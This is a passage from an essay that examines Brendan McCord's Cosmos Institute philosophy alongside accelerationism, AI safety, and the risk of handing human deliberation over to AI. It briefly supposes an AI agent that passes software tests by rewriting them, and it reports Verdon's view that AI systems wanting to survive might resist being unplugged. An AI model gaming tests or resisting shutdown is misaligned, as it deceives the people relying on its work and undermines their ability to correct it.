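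Accelerationism comes closest to misology in Verdon's use of "hyperstition", the theory that beliefs about the future help to bring it about. He says that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely, and that the risk would fall if they stopped thinking about it. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to ignore evidence of danger. The idea is partly right, since a company that trains a model to attack computer systems does create that ability. But studying a danger can also help prevent it, as when engineers study bridge collapses to build safer bridges.

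Verdon is willing to argue with his opponents, however. He gave the interview at a conference in Berkeley, among many of them, and offered to debate any of them. In April 2026, in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), he and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, debated whether anyone can or should steer AI.

Accelerationists can also reply that they were correcting an imbalance. Asparouhova's history in The New Atlantis presents the movement as "an overdue corrective" to years of gloom in Silicon Valley, and Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, describes it as a counterforce to people who wanted less growth or expected doom. Verdon says every AI laboratory was a "doomer lab" when he arrived in the San Francisco area, and he wanted to supply the antithesis so that a synthesis could follow. If so, McCord may have taken too literally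 some statements that Verdon exaggerated for effect. But this is an awkward answer to the charge of misology, because it defends those statements by their influence on opinion and not by their truth. The defense also holds only while the imbalance lasts, and Verdon thinks his side has won, at least for now, and that it is time for synthesis.

### Tool or embodiment

McCord's most ambitious argument is that all accelerationists must either take up moral philosophy or give up on human freedom. If AI is a tool, people have to decide what to use it for, which requires some idea of what is good, and technical progress can't supply one. If AI is instead the embodiment of nature's own drive to optimise, people are "passive agents of its amoral principles", and accelerationists can no longer claim to be liberating them.

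Andreessen would choose the tool, since he calls AI a "universal problem solver". He could add that markets already determine what tools are for, because companies build what customers will buy. McCord accepts that market signals help people shape better tools, but he is asking what is worth wanting, and those signals only show what people want now.

Verdon's physics commits him to something like the embodiment, but not to the passivity. Even a strong tendency in nature leaves people free to resist it. Evolution shaped human beings to reproduce, for example, and they invented contraception. Jezos and bayeslord assume this freedom when they urge readers to speed the process up, which would be pointless if nobody could do otherwise. In the 2026 interview with Hsu and two colleagues, Verdon still said both that nobody has the power to stop progress and that the world is far more steerable than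 most people think. After the first claim, he added that people can at least avoid causing unnecessary suffering on the way. This moral aim is odd for him, since he had just denied that suffering is an objective thing in physics.

The two options also leave out a lot. Hayek's market is neither a tool that somebody designed nor a cosmic force, and people can change how it works by changing the law. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, don't fit either description. If a programmer asks an agent to make a piece of software pass its tests, the agent might do so by rewriting the tests. The goal comes from a person, not from thermodynamics, but the agent, unlike a simple tool, chooses a method the programmer didn't intend.

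Agents strengthen the first half of McCord's dilemma. People who use them have to decide on a goal and how much freedom to give the agent in pursuing it, which takes more deliberation than using a simple tool. But even wise people who agree on exactly what an AI system should do could still fail to make the system do it. AI safety researchers work on this technical problem, which McCord's dilemma doesn't address.

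Verdon proposes that people and machines instead adapt to each other's interests, as trading partners do. He thinks doomers wrongly imagine machines as greedy humans. Present systems, he says, have little or no interest in their own survival, and if they acquire one, people who threaten to unplug them could provoke the conflict they fear. This may be good advice for dealing with machines that want to survive, but it doesn't help the programmer, because an agent can rewrite the tests without wanting anything for itself.

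## Why McCord asks for philosophy, 2024 to 2026

McCord thinks both camps argue about the wrong thing. They ask how to prevent a disaster or how to speed up growth, and he wants them to ask what the technology is for. The chart in the Cosmos Institute essay has one axis from pessimism to optimism and another from means to ends. McCord puts many existing movements on the left, "means-oriented" side. His third way is midway between pessimism and optimism, but it also moves toward ends, which a simple compromise between the two camps would not do.

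The label needs adjusting, because both camps have ends. Verdon has named an ultimate good, and many AI safety researchers hope for a world without suffering or death. McCord's complaint makes more sense if it is about how people treat their ends. The essay accuses effective altruists, for example, of putting arguments about competing ends "beyond rational inquiry". On this reading, the second axis measures how willing people are to question their goals, so someone with a grand goal can still be on the left.

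### Every target is a moral choice

In July 2025 McCord and Kushal Kansagra developed this point in the Cosmos Institute's *The Philosopher-Builder*. They argue that every technical framework contains a moral one. Their example is optimising for preference scores. Companies commonly train chatbots by showing people two answers, asking which is better, and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. A company that did only this would be treating what people want at that moment as what is good for them. If a student asks for help with an essay, the model might offer either a finished essay or some questions about what the student thinks. A tired student will probably prefer the finished essay. After enough ratings like this, the model will write students' essays for them, although nobody at the company decided that students shouldn't learn to write.

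Builders who don't answer the moral question deliberately therefore answer it by default, even if they stick to engineering. McCord and Kansagra say the usual defaults are what customers seem to want, what everyone in one's circle believes, and technical ideas that people stretch into worldviews. Their examples of such ideas are "Bayesianism as a theory of everything" and "thermodynamics as destiny", which are criticisms of the rationalists and e/acc respectively.

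The argument is sound but limited. A company can use preference scores as a rough guide without believing that they capture the good. The argument also doesn't show that builders need philosophy in particular, since a schoolteacher who had never read Plato could see what was wrong with the essay-writing model.

In the 2024 essay, McCord argues that only philosophy can free people from the dogmas behind their judgments. McCord doesn't expect it to settle the fundamental questions, but understanding why they are permanent "might amount to the only genuine knowledge available to us". In the meantime, McCord thinks reason should be the umpire. But an engineer who has to choose a training target by Friday needs an answer, and knowing that the question is permanent won't provide one.

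### Snell's objection

R. J. Snell made a deeper version of this criticism in The New Atlantis. He also wants a third way that includes philosophy, but he thinks McCord's umpire can't do the job. An umpire has to know the point of the game and think it worth playing, so someone who understood only the physics of a moving ball couldn't umpire a match. In the same way, people can use neutral reason to work out how to reach a goal, or whether their beliefs are consistent, but not which goals are worth having. Snell says that judging goals requires a "thick" account of the good, with definite commitments about human nature and what human beings are for.

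Snell takes his explanation of the problem from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. In the older ethics of Aristotle and his medieval followers, moral rules helped people move from how they are to how they would be if they fulfilled their purpose. Enlightenment thinkers kept the rules but dropped the purpose, so the rules no longer served a goal. Reading great books won't fix this, because the books contradict each other, and a reader with no tradition for weighing them may conclude that nothing is true. Snell recommends the Aristotelian tradition and notes that McCord's reading list goes straight from the ancients to the moderns.

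Snell's description fits the passage about the umpire better than the rest of the essay, where McCord isn't neutral. He opposes reducing morality to a single measure and wants to protect freedom, dignity and independence of mind. But reason acting as an umpire couldn't have produced those commitments, so Snell is right that McCord got them from somewhere else and should account for them.

Snell's own remedy also has a drawback. He admits that many people will find Aristotelianism false and choose another tradition, and that nobody can settle the matter from outside all traditions. An individual can accept this, but it is harder for a company that has to choose how one model will behave toward users from every tradition.

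### Reason, decentralisation and autonomy

The Cosmos Institute launch post, from the same autumn as Snell's review, sets out three principles for the institute. The first is reason, which McCord takes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. It means giving people access to many opinions so they can look for the truth. The second is decentralisation, from Tocqueville, who thought democracy depended on the associations citizens form for themselves. The third is autonomy, the freedom to think and act independently. Drawing on Aristotle, McCord says it requires self-mastery, rational deliberation and courage.

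Reason and decentralisation do little to answer Snell's objection, because they are mostly about how people should search for answers and who should decide. Autonomy does more to answer it. McCord says autonomy includes both freedom from outside control and the inner freedom to develop one's capacities and use them fully. This is a claim about what a good life contains, and it rules out, for example, a contented life in which one lets a machine make every decision.

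But people can deliberate carefully and still choose bad goals. A swindler may be self-controlled, rational and brave. Aristotle called the ability to reach any goal "cleverness" and reserved "practical wisdom" for people whose goals were good. McCord wants people to act in line with their "highest capacities". He may mean this to exclude the swindler, but he doesn't say in the launch post which capacities are highest.

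McCord has since tried to say more in two ways. *AI*, his paper for the Alliance for Responsible Citizenship, argues that the West contains several visions of the good life, including the heroic life, the Greek life of reason and the biblical life of family and devotion. He says liberalism discovered their shared belief that individuals are sovereign in pursuing excellence. If he is right, builders could serve that belief without choosing among the visions. But it is doubtful that the Bible ranks individual sovereignty so high, since Abraham is admired for obeying God.

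McCord's second attempt, the Cosmos Institute's *You Are Not a Function* (April 2026), takes up the German idea of *Bildung*. Wilhelm von Humboldt, who designed the University of Berlin, used the word for the free and harmonious development of a person's powers into a whole. McCord compares a person to a tree, which people can turn into lumber but which grows toward its own form. This is much closer to Snell, since it assumes there is something people could become. But McCord also says nobody can specify it in advance, because formation would then become mere training.

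The comparison with a tree weakens that last point, because a forester can describe a healthy oak before the acorn has sprouted. If people are like trees in this respect, Snell can fairly ask for a similar description of them. Otherwise, McCord needs another way to tell growth from mere change.

### Many builders instead of one king

McCord identified more opponents as Cosmos started work. In *What Can Aristotle Teach Us About AI?*, Lonsdale lists four approaches that McCord criticised on his podcast: those of doomsayers, accelerationists, regulators and techno-authoritarians. The last two differ from the others in their view of who should control AI, so they have no natural place on a scale from pessimism to optimism. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens, for example, may be very hopeful about the technology. In *How can we develop AI that helps, rather than harms, people?*, McCord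 cites Soviet bureaucracy and Chinese surveillance as warnings, and says that people must build for freedom or others will build for control.

McCord wants philosopher-builders to do that building, and the July 2025 essay offers Benjamin Franklin as their model. Franklin believed that knowledge shouldn't belong to clergy and aristocrats, so he set up a library whose members pooled their money to buy books. He thought dissent needed its own channels, so he trained and funded printers across the American colonies. He also left £2,000 that nobody could spend for a century, trusting later generations to be wiser than his own. McCord and Kansagra admire how he turned convictions into institutions. They don't mention that Franklin owned slaves for decades and printed advertisements for slave sales in his newspaper. Although he examined his own virtues methodically, he became president of an abolition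 society only in 1787, at the age of 81.

The same essay claims that moral clarity creates market opportunities. Its examples are the note-taking program Notion, the newsletter platform Substack and the Bloomberg terminal, which traders pay for because it helps them decide well. These examples were chosen after they had succeeded, and the essay doesn't count the thoughtful products that lost to addictive ones. McCord also gave a counterexample on the podcast with Green. They said a former head of an OpenAI research team went to the Oxford laboratory to study how machines could help people cultivate virtue, a question McCord thought hard to justify within a company's business model. If such important work is hard to justify commercially, builders can't count on the market to reward it.

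In Big Think's *Will AI erode human autonomy, or help us preserve it?*, a video made with Cosmos, McCord compares technology to a rocket. Engineers supply the thrust, and philosophy is the star tracker the rocket needs for guidance. Some technologists do without philosophy because they are absorbed in the puzzle in front of them, as McCord says he was during his years in start-ups. Others think computation can settle moral questions, or dismiss philosophers as irrelevant. Snell's objection applies to this comparison too, because a star tracker shows which way a rocket is pointing, but somebody still has to choose the destination.

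McCord doesn't want any one person to choose the account of the good. The video distinguishes *taxis*, the Greek word for designed order, from *kosmos*, evolved order. For McCord, Plato's philosopher-king, who discovers the truth and rules by it, represents *taxis*, even if the king is a superintelligence. Philosopher-builders are the *kosmos* alternative. Each may have only "a sliver of the truth", but together they can produce a better system, in which people can pursue many different ends. Though McCord doesn't present it this way, this is probably McCord's best answer to the demand for a single account of the good, because no builder has to be completely right if many try different answers.

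It works only if there are many builders. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and one company's decision about how a model behaves can affect hundreds of millions of people. McCord himself hopes to embed philosophical principles in "planetary-scale AI systems". When one laboratory builds a principle into a system that large, the result is more like a philosopher-king's decree than like Franklin's library, even if the principle is autonomy.

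### Handing over one's own judgment

McCord emphasises the danger, in place of extinction, that people will hand their own deliberation to AI until they live by an "autocomplete for life". They would start by letting it pick the next song and end by asking it which job to take or whom to marry. McCord told Green that being a bad navigator is no great loss, but that deliberating about one's ends is different. Love, family and wisdom can't be given to anyone "on a platter", because people have to pursue them for themselves. McCord also thinks that the ability to deliberate weakens with disuse, like a muscle, and that a free society can't govern itself if its citizens lose it.

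There is little evidence yet that this is happening. McCord often mentions the "Claude Boys", a late-2024 meme about teenagers who did whatever Anthropic's chatbot Claude told them. It began as a joke, but according to the Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude*, hundreds of people online then took on the identity. Bi describes a very clever friend who relies on ChatGPT's advice, including on where to eat. McCord also says that AI mediates 20% of people's waking hours, but the figure covers smartphones and other digital interfaces, so it is little help in estimating how often people let a chatbot decide for them.

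Better evidence would show whether people deliberate better or worse after using AI for a while. McCord asked Clark about this in a conversation at Oxford in May 2026, which the Cosmos Institute published. Clark said that Anthropic had used Claude to interview 80,000 people about their hopes and fears for AI. He thought the interviews had probably made them reflect, but Anthropic hadn't measured the effect.

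McCord told Green that some serious philosophers, "especially effective altruists", would argue that people ought to defer to AI because it may reason better about morals. The essay on the Claude Boys, published in August 2025, sets out four arguments on their behalf:

- People neglect large numbers and the distant future.
- Their moral instincts evolved for life in small tribes.
- They fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change.
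- They often don't even get what they want for themselves.

If an AI did better on all these counts, refusing its guidance could look negligent. But MacAskill, the only living philosopher McCord quotes here, says that we have almost no idea what the best possible futures look like, which is far from telling people to obey an AI.

McCord replies that even perfect results wouldn't make a good life if a machine delivered them, because choosing, making mistakes and learning from them are part of living well, and that an algorithm can't be a loyal friend or parent on someone's behalf. McCord also uses two of the arguments against their own conclusions. People who have almost no idea which futures are best can't be sure that maximising expected value is the right rule to give the machine. And if an AI shapes what people want, their satisfaction with it doesn't show that it serves them well. McCord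 accepts that some people who choose for themselves will make tragic choices.

This is persuasive about decisions within a person's own life, but much less so when somebody else would be harmed. If a machine diagnoses cancer more reliably than a doctor, the patient has no reason to die for the sake of the doctor's development. The arguments about scale and coordination are mostly about harm to others, so McCord's reply doesn't answer them. He comes closer when he draws on Adam Smith, who thought people should judge their conduct as an impartial spectator would. McCord stresses that this spectator has to be inside them. If people stopped developing moral feelings of their own, they might follow good instructions for a time, but they would become worse at noticing when the instructions were bad.

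Taking a machine's advice is also different from deferring to it. Clark told McCord that he had once given Claude his writing about a tense relationship with his father, and that Claude had told him to go and see his father. He could judge the advice because he had already thought about the relationship at length. He worries about people who do all such thinking with the AI. His experience suggests a workable rule of forming a view before consulting the machine.

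Koralus's group at Oxford is working on a tool for thinking that would use AI to raise further questions and counterarguments, in what Koralus calls an "inquiry complex". McCord contrasts this with nudging, which steers people toward a result that someone else has chosen. He returned to nudging in February 2026 with *Brave New Nudge*, a Cosmos Institute essay whose subtitle includes the phrase "The Kindest Threat to Freedom".

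### What Cosmos funds and who is attached

The Oxford laboratory is the largest of the institute's projects. Fellows can spend between a term and a year there or at a partner institution. Cosmos also runs a graduate seminar at Oxford for roughly equal numbers of computer scientists and philosophers. They might read Mill on how societies correct their errors and then hear from a researcher at the image-generation company Midjourney. Cosmos also gives small grants for quick prototypes, on a model borrowed from Cowen. McCord said in October 2025 that Cosmos had backed 100 projects in the past year with $2,000 to $10,000 each, which comes to $1 million at most.

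Cowen and Clark are still Founding Fellows. In June 2026, the Cosmos Institute's *Introducing the Cosmos Research Group* named eight new senior research fellows. Five of them work for AI companies: Séb Krier and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind, Houda Nait El Barj at OpenAI, Matthew Botvinick at Anthropic, and Ben Bariach at Microsoft. The other three are the philosophers Seth Lazar and Harvey Lederman and the political economist Andrew Hall, who also advises the cryptocurrency research team at Andreessen's firm. A separate arm, Cosmos Holdings, helps philosopher-builders start companies.

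These connections can help McCord's ideas reach the people who decide how AI models behave. They may also make it awkward for the institute to say that a company shouldn't build something at all. McCord told Green that the Oxford laboratory is valuable because it frees researchers from the business models that drive so much behaviour, but most of the new fellows still work for companies with such business models.

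### The problem of time

McCord wants technologists to reflect without pausing AI development, but reflection takes time. "You Are Not a Function" says that formation needs *scholé*, Aristotle's word for the leisure in which people can develop. McCord hopes that AI will eventually give everyone more of it, as Aristotle imagined shuttles that wove by themselves and freed people from labour. But the people building AI need it now, while they are competing with each other.

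In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR uses mostly software tasks, measures their length by how long they take a skilled person, and counts those a model can complete half the time. If that rate holds, the length will grow more than 40% during an eight-week Oxford term and about tenfold during a fellow's year-long stay. Even AI companies have trouble keeping up. Clark said in May that his team had studied and prepared for AI's growing ability to hack computers, but that Anthropic's Mythos model still arrived sooner than they expected.

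Clark concluded that people should do much more forecasting. McCord asked him whether Hamilton, Madison and Jay, who wrote the *Federalist Papers*, should have spent more time forecasting than debating human nature, and insisted that people also have to think about ends. The example is stronger than it may seem, because the delegates who wrote the US Constitution in 1787 could draw on Locke and Montesquieu. That let them finish in just under four months, about as long as one of METR's doublings. Questions about the good life also don't go out of date when a new model appears, so a builder can study them in advance.

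Applying the answers in advance is harder. Clark's example is when Claude should stop discussing someone's relationship and suggest talking to another person. If it steps in too early, it is paternalistic, but if it never does, some people may come to depend on it. He called this a "deeply frightening policy question" and said he didn't know how society would settle it. Locke wrote about paternalism, but his work doesn't settle when Claude should step in, and the right time may change as the model's advice improves. The ten-year pause that the group described by Weinberg considers feasible would give people time to work this out. Without a pause, by the time a company had spent a year on the question, few people might still use the model it had studied.
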